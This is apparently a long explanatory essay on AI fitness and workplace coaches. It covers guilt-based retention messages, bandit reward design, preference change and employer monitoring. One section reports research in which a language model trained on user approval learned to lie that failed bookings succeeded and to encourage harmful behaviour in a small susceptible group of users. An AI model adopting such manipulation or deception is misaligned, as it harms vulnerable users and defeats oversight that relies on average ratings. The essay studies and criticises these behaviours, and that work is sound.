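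PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* describes a study that followed people over time and found tentative signs that lonely people turn to chatbots for company and then become lonelier. The researchers called their analysis exploratory, and in one part of it more chatbot use didn't lead to weaker social connection later. HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports on a study led by Aalto University that looked at companion users over two years. It found that the apps may comfort people at first but can draw them away from important relationships.

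In 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how chatbots affect users' emotional well-being. AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions* calls it the largest study on the subject so far, and says its findings complicate claims by companies such as Meta about the benefits of AI companionship. Random assignment is the best way to separate a chatbot's effects from differences among the people who choose to use it, but it can only establish the effects of what researchers assign. If participants choose how long to talk, the heaviest users may be those who were loneliest to begin with.

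The Flourish trial assigned access at random, and its students became slightly less lonely. They used the app for only about five to 20 minutes a week, and it kept suggesting that they spend time with other people, so the result doesn't rule out harm from companions that people talk to for hours instead of seeing friends. Nobody has yet shown that companion apps in general cause lasting loneliness, but developers have enough evidence to treat a user's growing reliance as a warning sign rather than a success.

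### "Please don't leave me on my own"

Mara's coach wrote, "I look forward to our mornings. Please don't leave me on my own tomorrow." De Freitas and colleagues call this tactic emotional neglect, though they describe it as a response to a goodbye, and the coach used it in response to a missed run.

In their experiment, the plea kept people talking for the least time of the five tactics and was one of the two that put them off the app most. It might simply annoy Mara too, but the people in the experiment had met Jessie only 15 minutes earlier. Zhang and colleagues mention research on Replika users who came to think that their chatbot had emotional needs and that they owed it something in return. After months of daily conversation, Mara may feel something similar, and she could then run on a sore shin to avoid letting the software down.

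She would be making a sacrifice to meet an invented need. The coach won't spend the morning alone if she stays in bed, because the program does nothing for her until she opens the app or it sends her a message. The plea exploits her kindness and, by telling her that she matters to someone, her need for relatedness.

The plea also damages the working alliance. Mara trusted the coach to help her reach the half marathon, and the plea uses that trust to get her to keep the coach company. It is even worse if she is lonely, because it gives her another reason to organise her mornings around an app.

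This reply is the hardest to excuse of those discussed so far. The guilt message at least mentions a real pattern in her training, and the one-sided argument is true. A runner who enjoys role-play might ask for a coach that pretends to miss her, and that could be harmless fun. But the pretence should stop as soon as she starts deciding whether to run.

The coach can stay warm without making her earn that warmth by running. It could write, "I'll be here whether you run or not. What's putting you off tomorrow?" If she says that training alone has become dull, the coach could suggest a running club or a friend who might join her on Thursday, which would meet her need for company better than another conversation with the app.

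A developer would be more tempted to use "Before you go, I noticed something in your sleep data" than the plea, since it would probably work better and cause fewer complaints. If the data do show something that matters, the coach should say what it is immediately: "Your resting heart rate has been high all week, so a day off makes sense. Good night." A company can check for both tactics by repeating the Harvard test on its own coach. It only needs to send a few hundred messages saying good night or cancelling a run, some of them after months of simulated conversation, and count how often the coach lets the runner go.

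## What the coach is built to maximise

An AI coach can end up sending Mara guilt messages even if nobody at the company intends this. The developers only have to let it try several kinds of message and reward it for an outcome that guilt happens to increase. Several large apps already choose their reminders by trial and error, using an algorithm called a bandit.

The name comes from "one-armed bandit", an old term for a slot machine. A gambler facing a row of machines has to spend some coins finding out which one pays best before playing it regularly. In a coaching app, the machines are kinds of message, and the payout is anything the developers record as a reward. A contextual bandit also uses information about the person's situation.

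### How a bandit chooses a message

In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity*, Song, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) used a contextual bandit in a 30-day trial of messages that encouraged people to walk more. The bandit repeated four steps each day.

1. Observe the person's state. Participants filled in a short survey, and the algorithm used three of their answers: how confident they felt about exercising, how likely they were to join in if others were exercising, and whether they were more concerned with gaining something or avoiding a loss.
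2. Choose a message. The algorithm predicted the reward for each of four kinds of message, which dealt with tracking one's own activity, the benefits of exercise, the costs of inactivity, and what other people do. It then picked the kind with the highest prediction.
3. Record the reward. The participant rated the message from 1 to 5 for how appropriate or useful it was.
4. Update. The algorithm added the state, message and rating to its records and revised its predictions.

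The second step picks the message *a* with the highest expected reward, E(*R* | *x*, *a*), where *x* is the person's state and *R* is the reward. An algorithm that always followed this rule might never resend a good message that did badly once by chance. Song and colleagues therefore used Thompson sampling. For each message, the algorithm draws a random value from the range that is still plausible given the data, and it sends the message with the highest draw. A message with few ratings has a wide range, so it sometimes has the highest draw. The delivery company DoorDash gives a similar reason for using a bandit-like method to decide which couriers to contact. If it only messaged couriers who were already likely to respond, it would learn nothing about the others.

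In the trial, 54 people rated 941 messages, and each day the researchers randomly chose how to produce each person's message. Ready-made messages had an average rating of 2.62 when picked at random and 2.76 when picked by the bandit algorithm, not a clear difference. Messages written by a language model averaged between 3.79 and 3.89, whether the model or the bandit chose the kind of message. They were longer, which may partly explain their higher ratings.

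As the paper describes it, the bandit also couldn't learn which kind of message suited a discouraged person, only which kind people liked best overall. Its formula predicts a rating by adding an effect of the person's state to an effect of the kind of message. The state adds the same amount to all four predictions, so it can't change which one is highest. To match messages to states, the formula would need a term that combines the two. Such a term could make a coach more considerate, but it would also let the coach learn which people respond to guilt.

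The reward in this trial was a rating, so it favoured messages that people liked. Messages about the benefits of exercise received an average rating of 3.74, compared with 2.93 for those about the downsides of inactivity. But a message that people like doesn't necessarily motivate them. Among the 28 people who completed surveys before and after the trial, guilt about not exercising fell, while agreement that exercise is a waste of time rose. Neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of questions, and the second survey took place during final exams.

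Other trials have measured behaviour. *NudgeRank* (2024) describes an algorithm that sent daily personalised messages to 84,764 randomly selected users of a health app for 12 weeks. They took 6.17% more steps than users who got no such messages. In the randomised trial *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, text messages that an algorithm adapted to each patient helped people with diabetes take their medication more regularly over six months. Personalised messages can therefore help people, although the *NudgeRank* result doesn't show how much of the benefit came from personalisation rather than from getting any reminder at all.

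The pilot study in *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) measured a much shorter period, the half hour after each decision point. Its eight participants averaged 125 more steps in that half hour than they had in the week before the suggestions began. Half an hour is too short to show whether someone then walked less in the evening or was getting tired of the prompts. Song and colleagues note that the immediate gains in an earlier HeartSteps trial faded over time.

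### Duolingo's reminders and streaks

The language-learning app Duolingo published its notification algorithm in 2020. Duolingo's *hi its duo the ai behind the meme* explains it for general readers. Staff write the reminders, and a bandit algorithm picks one for each learner each day, with a completed lesson as its reward.

The engineers analysed about 200 million reminders and made two adjustments. Many learners practise regardless of what the app sends them, which makes any reminder written for keen learners look effective. The engineers therefore compared each reminder only with others sent to the same type of learner. They also found that reminders become less effective with repetition, so the algorithm lowers a reminder's score if the learner has seen it recently. According to Duolingo, within weeks more learners were completing lessons more often.

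These adjustments make the bandit better at identifying which reminder gets someone to practise, but they don't account for why it works. Duolingo says in its post that most people have dismissed a reminder and "probably felt a bit guilty in the process". The bandit records a lesson prompted by guilt as a success, but if a year of guilt puts someone off Spanish, it can't easily link that loss to reminders from months ago.

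People can produce the same result without a bandit algorithm. *Lessons From The Green Owl*, an account of four years at Duolingo, says the company launched a change only if it was neutral or positive on most of the measures it tracked. The article calls the long-term effect a ratchet because each change pushes those measures a little higher. Nothing similar protects things the company doesn't measure, such as whether learners resent the app.

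Duolingo also counts how many days in a row someone has practised, which it calls a streak. Streaks work largely through loss aversion, people's tendency to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. Missing a day means losing a two-day streak at the start and a hundred-day streak later on, although the hundredth lesson teaches no more than the second. The industry site Deconstructor of Fun shows a notification that plays on this: "It would be a bummer to lose that 36 day streak." In another notification, a character complains to his diary that his apprentice is ignoring him, which is closer to the plea from Mara's coach.

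There is little evidence on how well streaks work. *How Duolingo Engineered 50 Million Daily Users* reports that letting learners bet the app's virtual currency on keeping their streak raised the number of learners still using the app on day 14 by 14%. The figure is second-hand, comes without details of the experiment, and measures whether people came back, not how much they learned. A streak can also backfire when it breaks, as some of the posts about fitness apps suggested.

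A daily streak suits ten minutes of Spanish better than it suits running, because runners need rest days. If Mara's coach counts anything, it should count the weeks she followed her plan, including the rest days, and let her pause the count when something hurts.

### The 11.40 prompt

Algorithms can also learn when to send a message. *Is now a good time?*, by O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, describes a system that decided when Twitter should send notifications. In an experiment on the live service, the system got more users to keep coming back. The researchers also considered the user's experience, since people who get too many notifications may turn them off.

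The sixth reply to Mara could come from a system like this. Suppose her coach can send "Tap once to commit to 6 am" at any time in the evening and receives a reward when she taps. After a few weeks, its records show she taps 20% of the time at 7 pm, 35% at 10 pm and 60% at 11.40 pm. The algorithm will then usually send the prompt at 11.40 pm. It can do this without any data on whether she is tired or finds it hard to say no, and without anyone at the company looking at her record.

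The company is still responsible for the late prompt, because it chose to reward taps and let the algorithm send prompts at any hour of the evening. It was careless if it never asked why late prompts got so many taps.

The company could prevent this fairly easily by asking Mara during the day when she wants to discuss the next morning's run. If she chooses 7 pm, the coach would ask then instead of at 11.40. A coach that can't contact her late at night could still learn to message her after a bad day at work, so the company should also stop treating a tap as a success in itself.

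### One runner and three rewards

Suppose the coach can reply to Mara with either the guilt message or the question about her reasons. The probabilities below are invented. The first two rows cover a single night, and the third assumes the coach sends the same kind of message every time she hesitates.

| Outcome | Guilt message | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Mara opens the app tonight | 70% | 55% |
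| She runs tomorrow | 50% | 45% |
| She is still running in eight weeks and approves of the coach | 30% | 48% |

If the coach earns one point when Mara opens the app, the guilt message has an expected reward of 0.70 and the question 0.55, so the coach sends the guilt message. It also sends the guilt message if the point is for tomorrow's run, because the expected rewards are 0.50 for guilt and 0.45 for the question. If the point is for the eight-week outcome, it sends the question, which has an expected reward of 0.48 against 0.30 for guilt. Only the reward differs between the three cases.

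A developer could combine two of these rewards, giving one point for tomorrow's run and *w* points if Mara is still running happily in eight weeks. The guilt message is worth 0.50 + 0.30*w* and the question 0.45 + 0.48*w*, so the question scores higher if *w* is more than about 0.28. The company therefore only needs to value the eight-week outcome at a little over a quarter of one morning's run. If the one point were for opening the app instead, *w* would have to be more than about 0.83.

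Most companies would say they care about the eight-week outcome, but it is much harder to learn from than app openings. Over eight weeks, developers can collect 56 daily results on whether Mara opened the app, but only one on whether she is still running. By then she has received dozens of messages and perhaps had a cold, so developers can learn very little from that one result about the effect of any particular message. They can therefore end up rewarding the coach for app openings because they have so much data on them.

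It would help if the company randomly assigned each runner to one of two message styles for eight weeks and then compared the groups. About 120 runners in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one in the table, but detecting a smaller difference would take many more.

### Complaints about Fitbit's coach

In June 2026, TechRadar's *Fitbit's Gemini AI coach is giving users 'unhinged' fitness advice* collected complaints about Google's Fitbit coach. One Reddit user said the coach had asked why their walks were so slow. They explained that their dog stops to sniff things, and the coach said it understood, but it later asked whether they could "ditch the dog" to go faster. Another user said the coach had told them to ditch their toddler.

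Google's *A new, personal health coach is coming to Fitbit* had promised something more flexible, saying that users could ask for adjustments "when life gets in the way". A coach focused on pace treats a dog's stop to sniff as a delay, although the dog may be the reason for the walk.

These anecdotes don't show what Google trained or instructed the coach to do. TechRadar suspects that Google tuned it too strongly towards fitness and efficiency, but that doesn't easily explain why another user complained that it suggested a day off every day. TechRadar's Matt Evans thinks the coach may simply put too much weight on any context it has. When he didn't wear his Fitbit for a day, the coach called it "a full recovery day". The coach's behaviour could come from a narrow goal, poor use of limited data, or both.

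The coach remained unpopular in the autumn. In November, *Don't like Google Health's AI Coach?* (Persaud, 2026) explained how to turn it off, and later that month *Here's Why The Fitbit Air's AI Coach Is The Feature Users Dislike* (Stinson, 2026) reported that even devoted users seemed put off by it. But advice to ditch a dog isn't manipulative, because it is open and very easy to reject. A more tactful coach with the same narrow goal could be a bigger problem, because it might never mention the dog and just praise the user warmly after every walk without it.

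### Language models trained on users' approval

Unlike a bandit, which can only send messages from a fixed list that people wrote, a language model trained on users' feedback can produce manipulation that nobody wrote or thought of. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) showed this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training.

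The model talked to simulated users, played by other language models, who gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained it to produce more of what earned approval, then repeated the process. The conversations covered therapy-like support, travel bookings, risky personal decisions and politics. In the first experiments, bad behaviour could earn approval from all the simulated users. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use and telling users that failed bookings had gone through.

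A second experiment is more relevant to coaching. The researchers made only a small share of the therapy users susceptible, through backgrounds that suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. When this share was 2%, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the susceptible users' backgrounds didn't describe them as gullible.

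Average approval can easily hide harm to a small group of users. Suppose harmful encouragement raises approval among the susceptible 2% from 40% to 90%. Approval across all users rises by only one percentage point, but that is enough for training to favour the harmful encouragement. Someone who read 100 randomly chosen conversations would expect to find about two with susceptible users, and might attribute the harm in those to bad luck.

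Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. Williams and colleagues added safety examples to the training data, but even when these made up 75% of it, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. The examples did improve the model's scores on the safety tests, which could give a developer false confidence. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. But in the booking task, the trained model stopped lying about bookings and began to discourage people from travelling, for example by raising doubts about the weather.

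The researchers in these experiments used simulated users they had designed to be exploitable, and the models are old and small by current standards. The study shows that training on approval can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often this happens in real products. The sycophantic GPT-4o update and the experiments by Cheng and colleagues later suggested that real users also reward flattery with approval. But OpenAI described a model that flattered users in general rather than targeting a vulnerable minority.

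### Which version of Mara should judge

Better feedback wouldn't solve every problem, because a coach is meant to change what people want. Carroll, Foote and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) that developers usually train AI systems as if people's preferences were fixed.

In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she asks it to order fast food. If the assistant obeys her first request, it overrides what she wants now. But if it is built to maximise her future satisfaction, it may learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. She could end up eating badly and feeling content, though the Alice who first asked for help would be horrified.

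Carroll and colleagues describe this mathematically, using θ for a person's state of mind and *R*<sub>θ</sub> for how she would rate an outcome in that state. If her preferences are fixed, there is only one *R*. When they can change, she can rate the same outcome differently in different states, and the developer has to decide which ratings count.

One option is to maximise the sum of the ratings the person gives at each moment. In another of their examples, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to Bob, who doesn't want to see them. He rates the first exposure at −100, but it turns him into a believer, so he rates each later one at +100. The running total is −100, then 0, then +100, so a system that plans at least three steps ahead does best by converting him.

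Relying on the person's original wishes can also go wrong. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that follows this wish will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he hates it once he starts.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing the judge. The table applies them to Mara.

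| Who judges the coach | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Mara at each moment | The coach gains by making her easier to please |
| Mara at the end | The coach can shape the person who will judge it |
| Mara at the start | Her first goal may bind her after she has good reason to drop it |
| The Maras who would have existed without the coach | The coach can't help her want better things than she would have wanted anyway |
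| Mara at each moment, if the coach leaves the development of her wishes unchanged | The coach may be able to do almost nothing |
| Mara right now, ignoring the future | The coach can't take later harm into account |
| One version chosen as the "true" Mara | Somebody has to decide which version that is |
| Every possible Mara, each at least as satisfied as she would be without the coach | If they disagree enough, the coach can do nothing |

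The eight-week reward in the earlier example depends mostly on Mara's judgement at the end. Suppose the coach tries a third kind of message, telling her every few days that serious runners don't take rest days. With this message, there might be a 60% chance that she is still running in eight weeks and approves of the coach, compared with 48% for the question. The algorithm would choose it because Mara, having come to share the coach's view of rest, would be more likely to approve.

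Changing how far ahead the coach plans doesn't fully solve the problem either. A longer period gives the coach more time to change a person and benefit from the change, but a shorter one can miss harm that appears later, as when clickbait gets a click today and loses the reader's trust next month.

These deliberately simple examples show that each approach can fail, not that it usually will. Carroll and colleagues also note that people help each other acceptably without a complete theory of changing preferences. For Mara, a reasonable arrangement is to let her set limits when she signs up, decide each evening about the next day's run, and review the approach every few weeks. The coach shouldn't use a method she would have ruled out in January, even if it could teach her to like it by March.

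This arrangement is fairly cautious, and it suits running better than quitting smoking. A smoker who craves a cigarette at 10 pm may want the coach to leave her alone, even though she had asked it to help her through such cravings. Her earlier request should then count for more, provided she can still cancel it.

### Proposed remedies

Some researchers are trying to build longer-term goals into the algorithm. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* (2026), for example, uses data from earlier studies to prepare an algorithm meant to keep people active over the long term. These data can help when long-term results arrive slowly, but we can't use them to decide which version of the person should judge those results.

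Developers can also limit what the coach may choose. When Song and colleagues combined a bandit with a language model, the bandit picked the category of message and the model only wrote the text. This leaves a record of each choice, and a company could remove guilt and fear of loss from the list of categories. But a category can cover very different messages. "You've logged nothing for three days" counts as feedback on Mara's activity, but she may read it as an accusation. Someone therefore has to check the messages as well as their categories.

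A company could test whether a coach treats vulnerable people differently by running the same conversation with pairs of simulated runners who differ in only one respect. One might say that she always gives in when someone pushes her, while the other says she makes up her own mind. If the coach puts more pressure on the first, the company has found a difference that its average ratings would probably hide. This test will miss any vulnerability that nobody thinks to include, so the company should also read real conversations with users who have agreed to share them, especially users who give unusually high ratings.

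Alberts proposes going further and judging a coach by how well people manage without it. The app would teach skills such as planning and self-monitoring, then gradually reduce its support, and less use could be a sign of success. Alberts recognises that this conflicts with business models that depend on engagement, and suggests paid subscriptions that include a "graduation" phase. But a subscription doesn't remove the conflict, because users stop paying when they graduate.

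Falling use is also ambiguous, because runners stop opening the app both when they no longer need the coach and when they have given up. To find out which is true of Mara, the company could, with her agreement, turn off all prompts for two weeks and check how much she runs. If she keeps to her plan, the coach should send fewer messages. If she stops, it should ask her why before prompting her again, because she may need more help with planning or may have wanted a rest.

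## When the coach works for an employer

Unlike a runner who dislikes her coaching app, a worker usually can't delete a coach that her employer has installed, and its goals may have little to do with hers. If a call centre wants shorter calls, its AI coach will help her keep calls short, even if she would rather learn how to calm an angry customer. She can ignore its advice, but her manager may notice. What she tells the coach can also count against her later. Telling it that she still panics when someone shouts at her can help it coach her, but having that on file could hurt her at a pay review.

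Human coaches in companies have the same divided loyalty, because the employer pays them and the worker confides in them. They usually deal with it by agreeing at the start what the employer will hear. This agreement is harder to trust with software, because the software can keep every word and the employer can change its settings after the worker has spoken.

### Patty, call scores and coaching notes

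In February 2026, Burger King was testing headsets with an AI voice called Patty in 500 American restaurants (Durbin, 2026, *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets*). Workers can ask Patty how to make a menu item, and it alerts managers when the drinks machine runs low or a customer reports a messy bathroom. It can also track when employees say "welcome", "please" and "thank you", and share this with managers. Deseret News' *Burger King using AI to listen to employees' conversations* (2026) reports that the system starts listening when a customer pulls into the drive-through and stops when the exchange ends.

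Burger King describes this as coaching. It told the Associated Press that the aim was to help managers recognise their teams, and that it was "not about scoring individuals or enforcing scripts". Press reports differ on whether individuals are scored. Entrepreneur's *Fast Food Giant Is Using AI* says that Patty rates individual employees, while Verdict Foodservice describes managers checking how their whole outlet is doing. The difference may not matter much in a small restaurant. If one person takes most of the drive-through orders on a quiet morning, a manager with the rota can work out who isn't saying thank you.

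A count of polite words is also a poor goal for a coach. A worker can raise it by repeating "thank you" in a flat voice, while a colleague who makes a regular customer laugh gets no credit. Inc.'s *Burger King's new AI assistant is designed to be helpful* also reports that Patty nudges staff towards sales goals. Employers ordinarily want more sales, but it is hard to call these nudges support for a worker who earns the same whether or not customers spend more.

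Co-op Legal Services, part of the British grocery and funeral business, uses an OpenAI system to record and analyse calls from people who need help with wills, probate and estates. *Co-op Legal Services defends use of AI to monitor client calls* (Rose, 2026) sets out both sides after a whistleblower described the system to The Guardian. The system assesses more than 50 aspects of each call and sends managers pass and fail scores, which they use to analyse employees' performance. Tech Times UK's *You Are Being Watched* (2026) adds that the monitoring had begun only a couple of months earlier, covers dozens of staff, and also helps the company look for ways to sell more. One employee said it was unlike a supervisor occasionally listening in, because the system follows "absolutely every word that you say".

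The company has a reasonable defence. It says that reviewing every call helps it serve clients consistently well, meet its regulator's requirements and coach staff better, while people remain responsible for decisions. It could have added that judging staff on a complete record may be fairer than judging them on a bad call that a manager happens to overhear. Some callers are recently bereaved, and they have an interest in how staff speak to them.

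Co-op Legal Services also points out that it has received no formal complaints and that a recent staff survey contained no criticism of the system. This is weaker evidence, because a system only a few months old has had little time to produce grievances, and an employee whose manager sees her scores has good reason to complain anonymously. Using the data for sales is harder to defend as coaching. A call handler who lets a widow talk for ten minutes may be doing her job very well, but she will look slow if the company is searching the same calls for missed sales.

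EZRA, which sells coaching to companies, combines software with a human coach in a product called Loop. An AI system passes notes to the coach, which could save a worker from starting every session by explaining what has happened since the last one. Whether she can speak freely depends on who else can read the notes. Even if only the coach reads them, she is confiding in a person as well as the software, and if her manager can read them too, what she says could affect her appraisal without her knowing. She should be able to read and correct the notes before the coach sees them, and her employer should get nothing more detailed than totals for large groups.

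### Confidences as evidence

Workers also confide in AI systems that their employers didn't buy as coaches. Someone might ask her company's chatbot to explain a spreadsheet she is supposed to understand already, or to help her answer a manager who has upset her. In October 2026, Anthropic launched Smart Reports for companies that pay for the corporate version of its chatbot, Claude. According to InternetUA's *Claude показуватиме керівникам, коли працівники відволікаються від роботи* (2026), an administrator chooses a team and a period of up to 28 days. Claude then analyses a sample of the team's sessions and reports what people worked on, what they produced and how much it cost. It also identifies sessions that were unproductive or unrelated to work.

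The feature has sensible safeguards. It is off unless a company turns it on, it includes personal conversations only in the totals, and it hides names by default. Anthropic warns companies against using the reports to judge individual performance or make staffing decisions. Wilkins (2026) is harsher in *Anthropic Debuts Tool for Your Boss to Spy on Your Claude Chats*. "Spy" is unfair to the default settings, but a company can choose to show names, and a manager may still remember what he has read despite the warning. A worker needs to know which settings her employer has chosen before she admits to the chatbot that she is lost.

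A dispute at Meta shows why workers might worry. According to Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026), 26 employees allege that the company scored their productivity using keystrokes, screen content, messages and email, and used the scores to decide whom to lay off. A federal judge refused to halt the layoffs but said the case raised "serious questions". The allegations may turn out to be wrong, but workers can't tell when their data is collected how their employer will use it in later layoffs.

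Benjamin Granger, a workplace psychologist at the software company Qualtrics, distinguishes between listening to employees and monitoring them. He says employers who listen tell people what they collect, combine the answers and don't punish anyone, whereas monitoring is often secret and can have bad consequences for the individual. Qualtrics has a commercial interest in making listening sound benign, since companies use its software to collect employees' opinions, but the distinction is still useful for judging a coach. If the coach's record of an employee's bad week can affect her shifts, the employer is monitoring her, even if it calls the product a coach.

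Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute warns in the institute's *Your boss's AI may already be reading your Slack messages* of a "chilling effect" on what people say at work. She was talking about messages between colleagues, but the effect could be worse for coaching, because people would hide the problems a coach could help with. The coach's records would then make employees look confident and competent, without showing which of them needed training.

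### Whether monitoring improves work

Research gives little support to the common assumption among employers that people work better when someone is checking. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* describes a 2022 meta-analysis by Daniel Ravid and colleagues that covered more than 23,000 people in laboratories and workplaces. The meta-analysis found no correlation between how closely employers monitored people and how well they performed, but monitoring tended to increase stress. Cornelius König, who reviewed the field in 2025, thinks workers may briefly try harder and then go back to their usual routines.

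Monitoring can also improve what the employer measures while harming something else. In a 2020 study, electronically monitored truck drivers were less likely to exceed their daily limit on driving hours but more likely to crash. Perhaps they hurried to finish in time, although those two results alone can't show that.

Some employers have made better use of monitoring. An Australian mining company reduced fatigue-related accidents almost to zero with headbands that track brain activity. Most miners would probably accept an uncomfortable headband for that, because the danger is to them and the measurement is directly relevant to it. A study of remote workers on the freelance site Upwork had more ambiguous results. When the researchers let top performers turn off the monitoring software without telling them why, their productivity fell by nearly 20%. It didn't fall when the researchers told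 them they had earned the freedom through their impressive work. The software may have helped maintain productivity, but a sentence of honest praise apparently had the same effect.

Most of this research concerns monitoring in general and offers little evidence on whether it matters that the observer is an AI system. Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek tested this in four experiments, published in 2024 as *Algorithmic versus human surveillance leads to lower perceptions of autonomy and increased resistance*. In two of them, participants came up with ideas while a person or an algorithm monitored and evaluated them. Those under the algorithm criticised the surveillance more and performed worse. In the largest experiment, 814 people imagined working in a call centre. They felt they had less autonomy under an algorithm than under a human supervisor, and were more inclined to resist.

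These effects were smaller when the researchers said the algorithm was meant to help people develop rather than to evaluate them. This supports companies that use AI only for coaching. But it also gives other companies a reason to call their evaluation systems coaches, since the word may reduce resistance even when it is inaccurate. Real employees eventually find out what happens to their scores, unlike people in the study's imaginary call centre.

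A Canadian survey of more than 3,500 workers, also from 2024, found the same link between surveillance and autonomy outside the laboratory. People who believed their employer was watching them reported more pressure and stress, and less autonomy and privacy. But as with the surveys of athletes, stressed workers may be quicker to feel watched.

### AI coaches for sales agents

Workers may benefit more from monitoring when someone turns the information it collects into advice. Luo, Qin and colleagues tested this in randomised field experiments in which an AI system or a human manager trained telephone sales agents (*Artificial Intelligence Coaches for Sales Agents*, 2021).

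Agents in the middle of the rankings gained most from having an AI coach instead of a manager, while those at the top and bottom gained little. The weakest agents got more feedback from the AI than they could absorb, and the strongest disliked taking advice from it. When the researchers limited the AI's feedback, the weakest agents improved significantly more. Having the AI analyse the calls and human managers help with the coaching worked better than using either alone.

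This is encouraging for products like Loop that keep a human coach involved. It also suggests a problem with scoring a call against more than 50 criteria. A manager who tells a struggling call handler about every criterion she failed may leave her with no idea what to do first, but she can try a single suggestion like "let people finish their sentences" on the next call.

Some workers may prefer to hear criticism from software. *The Effect of Feedback Valence and Feedback Source on Employee Feedback Adoption* cites research in which employees felt less loss of face when negative advice came from AI, and rarely resisted it. That makes sense when nobody else knows about the mistake, but criticism from software would be much less comforting if a manager could also see the worker's score.

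The sales experiments measured how much agents sold, so they can't show whether agents would have chosen the training, or whether they felt more capable or just better drilled. A salesperson on commission may not care about the difference, but one whose employer raises everyone's target after each improvement probably will.

### The incentive to conceal

An employer may get more out of AI feedback if employees don't know it comes from an AI. Tong, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *The Janus face of artificial intelligence feedback*, ran a field experiment at a financial technology company to separate the quality of AI feedback from people's reactions to it. Some employees received feedback from an AI system and others from human managers, and the researchers also varied which source the company named.

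Feedback from AI improved performance by about 13% compared with feedback from managers. But telling employees that their feedback came from AI reduced performance by about 5% compared with telling them it came from a manager. Employees who believed it came from AI trusted it less and worried more about losing their jobs.

Suppose a team's performance with ordinary feedback from a manager is 100. If the two effects simply combine, AI feedback raises it to about 113 when the manager presents the feedback as his own, and to about 107 when the company discloses the source. Disclosure therefore lowers performance by about six points, although disclosed AI feedback still does better than the manager's own. A company that judges the system only by performance has a reason to let managers present AI feedback as their own.

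This would be trickery in the sense discussed earlier, because it gives employees a false belief about who is advising them. It also makes them less likely to question their scores. An employee who knows that software scored her call can ask whether it misinterpreted her accent or failed to detect that the customer was drunk. If she thinks her manager listened to the call, she will assume that he has already considered such things.

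An employee's distrust of AI feedback may be justified. If her employer is using her calls to train her replacement, she is right to worry, and hiding the system deprives her of a fact she might want to act on. In *The Double-Edged Sword of GenAI Feedback*, Zhang, Teuta and Tomeo describe a different reaction, "perceived devaluation", which is a sense that one's professional worth has shrunk and is distinct from fear of losing one's job. Someone who has spent ten years learning to handle difficult customers may feel this even if her job is safe.

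Tong and colleagues advise companies to explain what the AI is for and what it covers rather than conceal its use. Disclosure did less harm among employees who had been with the company longer, so the researchers also suggest giving AI feedback to experienced staff and having human managers give feedback to newcomers. This also seems sensible because newcomers have the least basis for telling good advice from bad.

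The long-term harm from concealment could easily exceed six points, but a performance experiment that ends before anyone finds out can't measure it. Employees may recognise the same phrases in each other's feedback and then have reason to doubt everything their manager writes. Ravid's meta-analysis found that workers who clearly understood how their employer monitored them and used the data felt more fairly treated and more satisfied with their jobs than those who got little explanation.

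### Software that directs staff

Some systems go beyond advice. Inc. reports that Patty can push staff towards sales goals and suggest who should cover a shift. The manager presumably still decides, but a busy manager may accept most suggestions, in which case the software is effectively scheduling staff.

Scores can direct people more forcefully than suggestions. Waite (2026), in *AI Is Monitoring and Scoring Fast-Food Workers' Every Move*, interviewed Corrin Kearney, who delivers pizzas for a Domino's in North Texas. The store uses technology from Drivosity that scores each trip from 0 to 100 on acceleration, braking, cornering and speed. A leaderboard in the store shows everyone's results. Kearney says that Drivosity "can effectively fire people," because managers write up drivers who score below 85 and these drivers eventually get locked out of the Domino's system.

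According to Kearney, drivers can lose points for braking hard to avoid a collision or accelerating to join a motorway. They then have to choose between driving safely and protecting the score that is supposed to measure safe driving. Kearney has to write up colleagues as part of the job, despite thinking the app misjudges them. A person therefore signs the warning, but this protects drivers only if that person can overrule the score.

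This is one driver's account of one store, and neither Domino's nor Drivosity answered Waite's questions. Employers and other road users have a legitimate interest in stopping drivers from speeding. But Drivosity also sells HustleTime, a feature that times drivers as they walk to the car, hand over the pizza and walk back, and stores can turn the results into a competition. The app serves the company's delivery times at least as much as the drivers' safety, because it rewards drivers for rushing on foot even though it penalises them for rushing in the car.

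Sport psychologists would call the leaderboard and the threat of a lockout a controlling style of coaching, which gives drivers little reason to corner smoothly on the way home. A coach designed to improve driving would show Kearney the moment of hard braking, ask what happened, and delete the penalty if Kearney had braked for a child on a bicycle.

QSR Web's *AI employee monitoring raises new questions, concerns* (2026) reports that scores and rankings from such systems can influence scheduling and discipline in fast food more widely. *It's Always a Losing Game* (2024) notes that managing people by algorithm began in gig work, where an app assigns individual jobs, and has since become common in traditional employment.

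### European rules for AI at work

American workers have few protections against this kind of monitoring. The European Union has adopted several rules that apply specifically to work.

| Rule | Who it protects | Main requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, ban on inferring emotions | Workers, as well as students | Employers may not use AI to infer emotions from biometric data such as faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons | In force since 2 February 2025 |
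| AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Workers whose performance or behaviour an AI system monitors and evaluates, among others | Employers must provide competent human oversight, keep logs, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system | Postponed from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 |
| Platform Work Directive | People who work through digital platforms, such as delivery apps | Platforms may not process data on a person's emotional or psychological state or private conversations, or use automated systems to put undue pressure on platform workers | Due in national law by 2 December 2026 |

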